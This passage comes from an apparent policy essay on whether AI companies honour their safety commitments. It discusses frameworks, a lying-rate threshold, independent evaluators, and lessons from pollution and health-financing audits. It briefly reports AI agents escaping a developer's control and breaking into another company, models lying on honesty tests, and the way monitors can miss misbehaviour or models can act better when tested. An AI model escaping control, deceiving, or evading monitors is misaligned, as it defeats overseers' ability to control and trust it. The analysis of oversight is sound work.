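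High scores also do not show that the promises had any effect. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. The members may have done more because of the commitments, or they may have joined the forum and signed early because they were already doing most of what the commitments covered. A single round of scores, taken at the end of 2024, is not enough to tell which explanation is right. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report within six months what they did for each promise and whether they changed anything because of it.

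### How many Seoul signatories published a framework

The commitments 16 companies made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 are easier to check because the companies promised to publish a document. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, which reproduces the opening of the text, signatories agreed to develop their most advanced models responsibly and to show how they would do so "by publishing a safety framework" on severe risks. The deadline was the French summit in February 2025. Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to 20.

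METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, keeps a list of what they published. In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* showed the following.

| What the signatory had published | Number | Signatories |
|---|---|---|
| A safety framework | 12 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
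| A related document | 2 | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework | 6 | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

The two companies in the middle row come closest to satisfying the promise in appearance only. IBM summarised its existing governance practices without providing a framework for severe risks. Samsung published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices, which is a legitimate subject but not the one the promise covers. Counting documents solely by whether "safety" or "governance" appears in the title would give a total of 14.

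At least two of the 12 were late. An earlier version of METR's list has nothing from Nvidia and describes xAI's framework as a draft. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that this draft, from February 2025, consisted largely of placeholders, and that the fuller version came out in August, six months after the deadline. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework nearly 16 months after the deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which collected evidence until 3 June 2026.

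The published frameworks also vary in substance, and METR warns that listing a framework does not mean endorsing it. Anthropic, Meta and xAI have each delivered the document they promised. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers rated Anthropic's the most detailed, with definitions, thresholds and levels of risk. They criticized Meta's for not disclosing its thresholds and for giving the board no power over releases. They credited xAI's with some useful thresholds, but found them in effect non-binding because the framework names nobody with authority to act on them.

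### Whether companies follow what they wrote

The Midas Project, a campaign group that Gallagher writes for, tracks how companies change and apply their safety policies. Two of its cases depend on a specific sentence in a company's framework.

In August 2025 xAI set a rule that it could not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of how often a model contradicts what it otherwise treats as true. According to Gallagher, xAI released the coding model Grok Code Fast 1 a week later, even though it scored 71.9%. The company argued that the threshold did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher replies that coding models often work on their own, which arguably increases the risk that they escape human control.

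A threshold does not bind a company that can decide which models the threshold covers after seeing the score, even if it may be reasonable to exempt some specialised models from a test of honesty in conversation. The Future of Life Institute later reached the same conclusion about xAI because its reviewers found no procedure that connected a breached threshold to the decision to release.

Gallagher gives the lying rate for a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, as 49%, just under the 50% limit. As with the districts that reported exactly 90% coverage, this score could reflect either gaming or honest work that stopped once the model passed. Even without gaming, the limit was easy to meet, because a model could lie in almost half of the test cases and still pass.

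In its framework, Google promises to evaluate a model again when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked for the new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the earlier evaluation applied. Asked again, the spokesperson said that Google had also run further safety evaluations and found no reason to hold the model back.

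The following week Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, with separate documentation. Gallagher infers that the new Deep Think had already been running on this model, which would mean that the public used an undisclosed model for seven days. The inference is plausible but unconfirmed. If Google did run the additional evaluations, it may have done the work its framework requires but not published it. That would be the reverse of checkbox compliance, but outsiders would find it hard to tell the two apart from the published documents alone.

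OpenAI had a similar dispute that month. It classified GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as highly capable in cybersecurity, and its framework appeared to require that such models have safeguards against acting contrary to their instructions or their developers' intentions. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that can also work autonomously for long periods. It admitted that it had no robust way to measure that ability. Two outside commentators, Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz, found the wording clear. No independent body existed to settle the question before the release.

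Gallagher writes for a group that campaigns against such practices, and she selected cases where companies looked bad, so we can't infer from them how often companies follow their frameworks without incident. In all three cases, however, the company itself interpreted the rule, and did so in a way that allowed the release.

### The Future of Life Institute's index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for action on extreme AI risks, publishes a broader comparison twice a year. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. The institute's staff compiled public documents, test results and press reports, and sent the companies a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, and could decide how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged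 the area grades.

Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to stop if their models came close to stated danger thresholds. Anthropic no longer promises to pause unilaterally. OpenAI's revised framework lets it adjust its requirements according to what competitors do. The reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled its framework's earlier pause commitments.

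A company can stay in full compliance with a promise by rewriting it. An auditor who compared the company's conduct with its framework in July 2026 would find no breach, though the same conduct might have broken the 2024 version. An audit therefore has to start with the earlier versions and the dates of the changes.

The index also found a timing problem, similar to that of the panel that met for ten minutes after managers had fixed the release date. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how the timing of its outside tests related to internal use of its models, and it said that the testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The tests were real, but they came too late to protect against anything the model might have done during that period.

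The three leading companies' grades are higher for sharing information than for preparing to control far more capable systems. On sharing information, Anthropic received a B+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a B−. On "existential safety", which covers that preparation, Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+ and Google DeepMind a D. Part of the difference must be because publishing a document is much easier than controlling such systems, which nobody yet knows how to do.

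Like the study of the White House commitments, the index depends heavily on what companies choose to reveal. The Future of Life Institute says that it can't verify individual claims, has to assume that official reports are true, and struggles to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. Some of its indicators reward formal acts. The ten on information sharing include signing the EU's code of practice for AI models, reporting to a G7 scheme, endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised, and answering the institute's survey. A company could quickly improve on all four. Reviewers can ignore weak indicators, which makes the grades harder to game than a fixed score but also harder for anyone else to reproduce.

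The choice of reviewers also matters. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several panel members share its concerns. A panel with other views would probably have given some higher grades, but it would have been less likely to dispute that the companies had changed their pause pledges, since that depends mainly on comparing old and new documents.

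Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models openly, because their customers decide which controls to add. It gave AFP a similar answer, reported in NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The objection is partly fair for indicators about safeguards that only a model's operator can run. But it doesn't explain why Mistral lacks the safety framework it promised in Seoul, since Meta has also released open models and did publish a framework.

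The institute says it aims to create reputational pressure, which would work only if companies care about their grades. Its chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside companies, and cited the five of nine that answered it. But a company can answer a survey without changing its practices, and xAI, which had always replied before, did not reply for this edition. Evidence that a company delayed a release or added a safeguard because of a poor grade would better support Tegmark's claim.

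### The case for formal compliance

Documents can still be useful. Somebody has to write a safety framework and keep it up to date, and that person then has a job, colleagues and a reason to ask other teams for information. Anthropic's framework, for example, provides for a Responsible Scaling Officer and for outside reviews of its risk reports. Once a test is on the list of steps before a release, a manager who wants to skip it has to tell someone. In the health district, an officer who is responsible for cold storage on paper may eventually be embarrassed by the temperature readings.

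A written commitment also gives critics specific terms to cite. The Midas Project could challenge Google and xAI because Google had written down when it would test again and xAI had chosen a number. Nobody can accuse Mistral of breaching its framework, since it has none. Companies that make the most specific promises may therefore be accused most often of breaking them, and a count of alleged breaches would make the least committed companies look best.

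Law can later make such a text binding. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the Seoul commitments when companies signed them but said that regulation would have to follow, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Some regulation has since followed. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes how California's law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. New York has passed a similar law, and the EU's code of practice asks for similar documents. Lawmakers could write these rules quickly in part because companies had already shown what a framework looks like.

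If the law punishes a company for departing from its own text, the company has a reason to write less. A promise to "consider appropriate measures" is much harder to break than a promise of five specific safeguards. Gallagher reports that Anthropic did not submit its detailed voluntary policy under the California law, but published a separate and much thinner document that defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. Anthropic may have had a good reason, since a company that expects to learn more about a risk will not want to consult its lawyers before every improvement. The result still resembles decoupling, with a full policy for the public and a short one for the regulator. Minimum standards for the content of a framework would reduce the problem. Raising California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation might also help, but without minimum standards it would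 make vague wording even more attractive.

Some evidence from corporate diversity programs suggests which formal steps are likely to matter. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), followed 708 private American workplaces from 1971 to 2002 and compared employers' efforts to bring more women and Black people into management. These measures can all look equally good in an annual report, but the broadest gains followed when an employer made someone responsible for the result, through a plan, a committee or full-time staff. Diversity training and performance reviews of managers did the least, though they worked better where someone was also responsible.

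If AI companies are similar, a framework that names a person with the power to stop a release should change practice more than one that sets out principles. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found the leading frameworks weak on this point. OpenAI's leadership can override its internal safety group, and it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without its executives' agreement.

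To show that safety frameworks changed practice, a researcher would need to compare companies with and without one over time. In an invented example, companies that published a framework arranged outside tests for 40% of their releases before the Seoul summit and 70% afterwards, while companies that published nothing went from 10% to 35%. Testing rose by 30 percentage points in the first group and 25 in the second, so at most a small part of the increase could plausibly be due to the frameworks. A researcher who looked only at the later figures would see 70% against 35% and conclude that publishing a framework doubles the testing rate.

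A company's internal records would be more persuasive than any count of releases. The most useful records would show that a framework had burdened the company, for example by making it postpone a launch after a model failed a test, leading the responsible officer to refuse a release, or raising a budget as a threshold came near. Many of these events leave dated records, and a company could publish those dates beside the date of each release decision.

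## What independent verification changes

A company's internal records can persuade outsiders only if someone with no stake in the answer reads them. Even an outside auditor has a stake if the company under audit chooses and pays them, because they then have good reason to keep the client happy. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested how much this conflict of interest matters in a randomised trial with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

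### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Gujarat requires industrial plants that could pollute heavily to submit an environmental audit every year. A private auditor visits the plant, measures what comes out of its chimneys and drains, and reports the readings to the state's pollution regulator. Under the usual system, each plant chose its own auditor, agreed the fee and could hire someone else the following year.

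In a hypothetical example, an auditor earns $500 a year from a plant and expects to keep it as a client for five more years. An honest report that the plant breaks the law puts $2,500 of future fees at risk. If the regulator catches one false report in fifty, the penalty must be at least $125,000 to outweigh those fees, which is 250 years of income from that plant. A regulator is unlikely to fine a small firm that much. But if next year's work does not depend on this year's result, most of the temptation to lie goes away, and a much smaller penalty may be enough.

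The trial ran for two years and covered 473 plants. Duflo and her colleagues left about half of them under the usual system, chosen at random, and placed the rest under a reformed one with four new features:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not shop for a lenient one.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, set to cover the cost of a proper audit.
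- Other technical staff returned to a random sample of plants soon after the audit and measured the same pollutants again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat measurements.

Under the usual system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For particulates, the fine dust in smoke, they reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, while repeat measurements put the share at 59%. At least 52% of plants therefore passed when they should have failed. The repeat measurements also showed that the cluster of reports just under the limit was not mainly due to plants honestly keeping their emissions there.

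Auditors under the reformed system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. If the same proportion held for particulates, the 52 undeserved passes would fall to about ten. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come just from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

The plants' emissions also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical difference between a plant's reading and the mean. The worst polluters made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations and could now see them. The researchers measured emissions in a separate survey, so this result does not depend on what the auditors wrote.

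The trial can't show which of the four features had the largest effect, because every plant in the reformed group got all four and no group got only some of them. Pay for accuracy started a year after the others, but a before-and-after comparison wouldn't isolate its effect, because the auditors had more experience by then and other conditions may have changed. Testing every combination of the four features would take 16 groups. In a sample of this size, each group would have about 30 plants, which is too few to detect anything but a large difference between two groups.

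The features probably also depend on each other. An auditor with a guaranteed client and a fixed fee has no reason to please the plant, but can save money by inventing readings instead of visiting. Repeat checks guard against this. A government that adopted only random assignment, which costs almost nothing, might get much of the benefit or very little, and it could not cite the 80% figure to support its choice.

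### Recounting registers and tracing patients

A pollution auditor checks a few readings at each plant, but a health scheme may pay a clinic for thousands of small services, such as births attended by skilled staff. Funders usually verify the clinic's claims for payment in several steps.

1. A verifier visits the clinic and counts the births in its register. If there are only 92, the scheme pays for 92. This catches a padded invoice but not a padded register, which was also the weakness of Gavi's audits.
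2. Someone takes a random sample of the 92 names and looks for the women in their villages, to ask whether they gave birth at the clinic.
3. A second body repeats part of the work, in case the first verifier was careless or had come to an understanding with the clinic.
4. If the claims were false, the funder imposes a penalty beyond refusing to pay.

*Exploring implementation practices in results-based financing* (Antony, Bertone and Barthes, 2017) describes how such a system worked in Benin, where the World Bank funded a pilot in eight districts from 2012. Clinics earned a set amount for each service, such as $0.71 for an ordinary consultation, $15.30 for a birth and $30.60 for curing a tuberculosis patient. Technical assistants from a contracted agency compared each monthly invoice with the clinic's registers. District health officials scored quality each quarter with a checklist of about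 100 items. Some of those officials worked in the local hospital, so a randomly chosen team from another district's hospital scored it instead. Community organisations were supposed to trace patients every quarter and make unannounced visits.

The gap between what clinics claimed and what verifiers accepted averaged 4% for new users of family planning and 51% for patients referred to hospital. These gaps can't be read as fraud rates, because verifiers also rejected real services that did not meet the standard, such as a fourth antenatal visit at the wrong time. Clinics were paid for a referral only if the patient arrived at the hospital, so an honest clinic could easily claim for someone who never got there. The gap for each service stayed about the same from 2012 to 2015, which suggests that clinics either did not learn to bill more accurately or saw little reason to.

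In the first round of tracing, the community organisations failed to find between 12% and 47% of the patients. Some of those patients may have been invented, and others may have moved, given a false name or lived somewhere the interviewer didn't want to go. The organisations received a lump sum however many patients they found, so they had no financial reason to favour the clinics or to keep looking. The interviewers they hired earned too little to cover their costs. The Gujarat trial dealt with the same problem by checking its auditors' work and paying them for accuracy.

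Verification was expensive. Between July 2013 and June 2014 the scheme paid clinics and hospitals about $1.94 million in bonuses and spent about $960,000 on verification, or roughly 50 cents per dollar of bonus. Community organisations received 61% of the verification money, but nobody systematically analysed the information they collected, and they never made the unannounced visits. These figures exclude staff time. In the summer of 2015 the agency's district assistants spent 67% of their hours on verification, and they complained that this left too little time for coaching clinics. Bonuses arrived three and a half to eight months after the end of the quarter in which staff had earned them.

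The penalty was the weakest step. Officials in the capital usually preferred a conversation to a fine, even when a clinic had clearly over-reported. The model of false reporting from earlier shows what this does to the clinic's incentives. If the scheme only refuses to pay for the false units it finds, the penalty *F* is equal to the payment *b*, and the number of false units is

*m* = *b*(1 − *p*)/*k*.

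This is above zero unless the verifier finds every false unit. With *b* = 1, *k* = 2 and a 50% chance of detection, the clinic adds 0.25 false units to each real one. To make even the first false unit unprofitable, *F* must be at least *b*/*p*, which is twice the payment here. Without a penalty that large, a clinic that over-claims risks only its reputation.

Average quality scores rose over the pilot, from 39.3% to 71.4% for health centres and from 52.4% to 84.9% for hospitals. But the checklist mostly covered equipment, materials and the state of the building. A clinic could buy everything on it and still give poor care, so the scores are better evidence of what clinics bought than of how they treated patients.

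All three researchers disclose that they had worked for the agency that did the verification. That gave them unusually good data and some reason to be kind to the scheme, which makes their criticisms more believable. They also draw on World Bank case studies of verification in several countries, and recommend that funders keep checking but concentrate on the claims where errors would cost the most and on clinics with unusual figures, plus a random selection of the rest. Whether a check is worth its cost depends on the payment at stake. In Benin, if it costs $5 to trace a patient, that is seven times the payment for an ordinary consultation but a sixth of the payment for a tuberculosis patient.

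Verification can also take a smaller share of spending as a scheme grows. Antony and colleagues cite a study of Burundi in which verification took 25% to 30% of the budget during the pilot and 16% of total costs in the national scheme. In Benin, managers suspended community tracing while they designed a better method.

### Who chooses the evaluators of AI companies

AI companies have long hired outsiders to test their models, but usually gave them only the model and little time to test it. Two companies promised much more in September 2026, after AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped OpenAI's control in July and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and committed Anthropic to letting independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman said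 the same day that OpenAI would do likewise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes his promise of "employee-like access".

In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers and organisation leaders asked that evaluators keep full editorial control and accept no payment that depends on their findings. They also asked that AI companies own no part of the evaluators, do no other significant business with them, and bring in several organisations that can say publicly where they disagree.

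Both companies choose their own evaluators. Anthropic picked METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and OpenAI picked METR and the research labs Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can in many cases also approve each member of the team. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) Firms in Gujarat also chose their own auditors before the reform. Neither company appears to have picked a lenient evaluator, and critics of OpenAI's terms have praised its choice of partners. But an evaluator that publishes a damaging report has no guarantee of being chosen again.

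On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. Each also promised to bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and to have a board committee receive the results and see that any problems are fixed.

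Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government does not appoint the auditor and that the signatories did not agree on a common testing method. They plan to meet regularly and set their own standards. A company can therefore design its own controls, choose its auditor and have the findings reported to its own board. A board committee may examine those findings closely, particularly if its members could later be sued, but it shares the company's interest in a favourable result.

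### What the evaluators may see and publish

Companies and evaluators spent October negotiating over secrecy. Much of the information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risks, such as how the company trained it, is also what competitors most want. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outsiders could publish, and that Anthropic later became more flexible. The table compares the most open arrangement at Anthropic with one of the better documented ones at OpenAI, as described in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and by Mother Jones.

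| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people with company hardware and office space | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records, which OpenAI may withhold for reasons of security, intellectual property or feasibility |
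| Publication | No veto over findings; Anthropic may require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material, though not just because a finding is unfavourable |

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio broader access and publication rights after that review.

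At OpenAI, the biggest complaint is about conversations with staff. Apollo may talk to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive discussion. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages, and that talking to employees matters because they "help you find your blind spots".

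Apollo also can't publish something an employee said unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a weekend. Apollo would have to find this in the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This rule protects the company from gossip and still gives readers a warning, but it works only if the engineer talked to Apollo.

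OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but argues that it does not meet Altman's pledge. He seems right, because an ordinary employee does not need permission to talk to a colleague. Still, "employee-like access" has the same weakness as "20% of the compute". Altman did not list what an employee can see, so OpenAI can call almost any generous arrangement a version of it. OpenAI's announcement, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, tied the programme to the White House Accord, which only asks for an independent assessment of safety controls, and OpenAI has a much better claim to have kept that promise.

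### Evaluators' money

METR has gone furthest in refusing money from the companies it evaluates. It runs on donations and won't accept any that employees of leading AI companies make or direct. This policy loses it donations, because many of the people who care most about its subject and have money to give work at those companies. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR was seeking around $5 million for each of its main lines of work in 2026.

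METR does accept free use of AI companies' models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that Anthropic provided free use for METR's autumn assessment, and that METR used it mostly to analyse data. This may be worth a lot, but METR probably depends more on access itself. An organisation whose reputation rests on seeing inside AI companies has a reason to stay on good terms with them, even if it takes no money from them.

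Other evaluators have closer commercial ties. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture is a large consultancy that sells AI services, so readers of its findings would need to know how much other business it does with Anthropic. Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. Refusing that much money is good evidence of sincerity, but a company should not be able to acquire its auditor, and the Forum's conditions would rule that out.

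Nobody has yet built the equivalent of Gujarat's central pool for AI. Companies could pay a levy into a fund, and a public body could use it to hire evaluators and assign them by lot. One difficulty is the small number of qualified organisations. With 100 auditors, a company has a 1% chance of drawing the same one next year, but with four the chance is 25%, so an evaluator would still have some reason to think about future visits. Companies would also want to vet anyone who would see their secrets. Even so, with a levy, an evaluator's income would not depend on the goodwill of one company.

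### The dismissals at OpenAI

An outside evaluator depends on insiders who know where the problems are, and the company can dismiss those insiders. In early October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal first reported the firings, and the two sides then publicly gave conflicting accounts.

Two of the three fired researchers had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, according to NPR reporting carried in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him verbally, without details, that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, even though "talking to METR was my job". He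 believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) includes OpenAI's full statement. The company said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers described in their open letter. It denied that the firings were related to raising safety concerns and said it had never dismissed anyone for that. It also said it was still finalising contracts with outside assessors.

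OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled, and they say it never told them, so an outsider cannot decide between the accounts. The two sides may largely agree on the facts, since a researcher can believe he is doing his job by answering an evaluator's question while his employer believes he has disclosed a secret. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the firings as a pretext to pull back from METR. That did not happen, at least not completely. METR was one of the four evaluators OpenAI announced in November, though with a narrower assignment than it had proposed.

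Whoever is right, the episode probably made other employees more careful about talking to evaluators. Both sides would benefit from a written rule on what staff may tell evaluators, and from letting evaluators interview staff in private, which METR had asked AI companies to allow. If OpenAI had published such a rule before the dispute, it could have pointed to the clause it thought the researchers had broken.

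### What evaluators had delivered by the end of November

The most substantial result is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR spent eleven weeks at the company with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staff numbers. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

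Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR had negotiated the right to say so, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would show competitors how to speed up too. This is a serious argument, but Anthropic gains commercially from the secrecy. Readers still have to trust METR's conclusion without seeing all the evidence, though that is much better than having to trust Anthropic's.

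McCandlish also said that this assessment had started well before the September promise and was separate from it, so Anthropic cannot count it toward the pledge. The assessment does still show what this kind of access can produce.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible, though not certain, that the models had already passed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. An outsider with access to private data thus reached a less reassuring view than Anthropic on a question the company would otherwise have settled by itself.

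The main published result at OpenAI came from a pilot that began before the September pledge. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new weaknesses. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. The evaluators had agreed not to reveal independently whether OpenAI had redacted anything, so readers of the summary know less about its gaps than readers of METR's report on Anthropic do. OpenAI said it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes. The equivalent in the health schemes would be to stop after the first clinic visit and accept the clinic's word that its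 register is now correct.

OpenAI signed the agreements for its new programme only on 16 November. If Apollo's four months started then, its work will run until about the middle of March 2027. The four evaluators will also study largely different subjects. Apollo will look for signs that models work covertly against their developers, METR will examine OpenAI's largest training run of one particular type, Transluce will review the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models. This covers more topics than four studies of one question would, but hardly any evaluator will repeat another's measurements the way the second team did in Gujarat.

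### Audit duties in state law

A company can end voluntary evaluations whenever it wants. Two American states have started to legislate. Illinois will require audits of AI developers starting in 2028, and California provides for a registry of AI auditors.

A legal duty prevents a company from skipping an audit, but the company may still be able to choose a lenient auditor. Gujarat also required audits, and for years plants met the requirement with false reports. The effect of the Illinois duty will probably depend on factors such as who selects the auditor, whether the state sees the full report, and whether anyone repeats the auditor's work.

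By itself, a registry is mostly a list of auditors that companies can hire. It could help if it also showed who had audited which company and for how much, and if the state could remove auditors whose work failed a repeat check. A state that wanted to copy the Gujarat reform could also draw auditors from it at random.

### What an auditor can confirm

The Gujarat auditors had a great advantage over anyone who audits an AI company, because an instrument can measure dust in smoke, while no accepted instrument measures whether an AI model is safe. The law also sets a limit for dust, and a second team can repeat the reading the next week.

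This limits what the auditor in the White House Accord can contribute. The auditor assesses whether a company's controls "are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Suppose the control is a program that reviews everything an AI agent does and alerts a person when something looks dangerous. An auditor can confirm that it covers every action, that alerts arrive within an hour and that someone reads them. These checks are useful because they can reveal a control that has been switched off. But the program could operate as intended and still miss most of the behaviour that matters.

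A better test would plant known bad actions and count how many the program catches. If it catches 190 of 200, the auditor can report a 95% catch rate. But that figure applies only to the kinds of bad action the testers thought of. A capable model might do something they had not imagined, and it might behave better when it recognises a test.

Sample size also matters. Suppose an evaluator gives a model 300 opportunities to misbehave and it takes none. A model that misbehaves 1% of the time would pass all 300 tests with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the evaluator can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1%. But if the model takes a million actions a day, a rate just below 1% would still mean almost 10,000 bad actions a day. Ruling out a rate of one in a million with the same confidence would take about three million tests, all representative of real use.

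Evaluators acknowledge these problems. Three of them spent six days on site investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, even though they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than that of human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that good methods were lacking for understanding what groups of AI agents are doing. More access would have added to their reading without providing those methods.

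Even a well-defined number can stay uncertain after months of work. METR's main estimate of Anthropic's acceleration was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. If a company had promised to take some step once its rate of progress doubled, METR could not have said whether that condition had been met.

Apollo has promised to list the questions it could not assess at OpenAI. Anyone who makes money or restraint conditional on an audit should decide beforehand how to treat such questions. A foundation that grants compute unless the auditor finds a problem gives the laboratory a reason to be hard to audit. If the foundation grants compute only when the auditor can confirm that the condition was met, the laboratory has a reason to open its records, but it may lose the grant because no suitable test exists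 yet.

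## What separating the measurement from the reward changes

An auditor checks a figure that somebody had reason to distort. A principal can also try to remove that reason by separating the reward from the measurement or from the person who makes it. The Gujarat reform did this for auditors when it stopped plants from choosing and paying them. People call this "delinking", but they use the word for three different arrangements.

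In the measles district, the donor could keep paying for vaccinated children but send its own surveyors to count them. The health office would still have to earn its payment, but would no longer produce the number that determines it. Alternatively, the donor could leave the payments unchanged and open a confidential channel for nurses to report spoiled vaccine to someone who will not pass on their names. This would bring in honest information but give the donor no grounds for withholding money. The donor could also hand over the money regardless of coverage, in which case the office would gain no more money by reporting a false figure or by vaccinating more children.

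### Paying on outside surveys in Central America

The Salud Mesoamérica Initiative paid governments according to the results of surveys that the governments did not carry out themselves. It aimed to improve the health of mothers and young children among the poorest fifth of people in Central America and the Mexican state of Chiapas. The Gates Foundation, the Carlos Slim Foundation and Spain's aid agency funded it, and the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) ran it. Under the terms described in *Supply-side interventions to improve health* (Mokdad, Palmisano and colleagues, 2018), donors paid half the cost of each project and the government paid the rest. If the government then met 80% of its targets, it got back half of its own contribution, which it could spend on any health programme. On a $10 million project, a government would put in $5 million and could recover $2.5 million.

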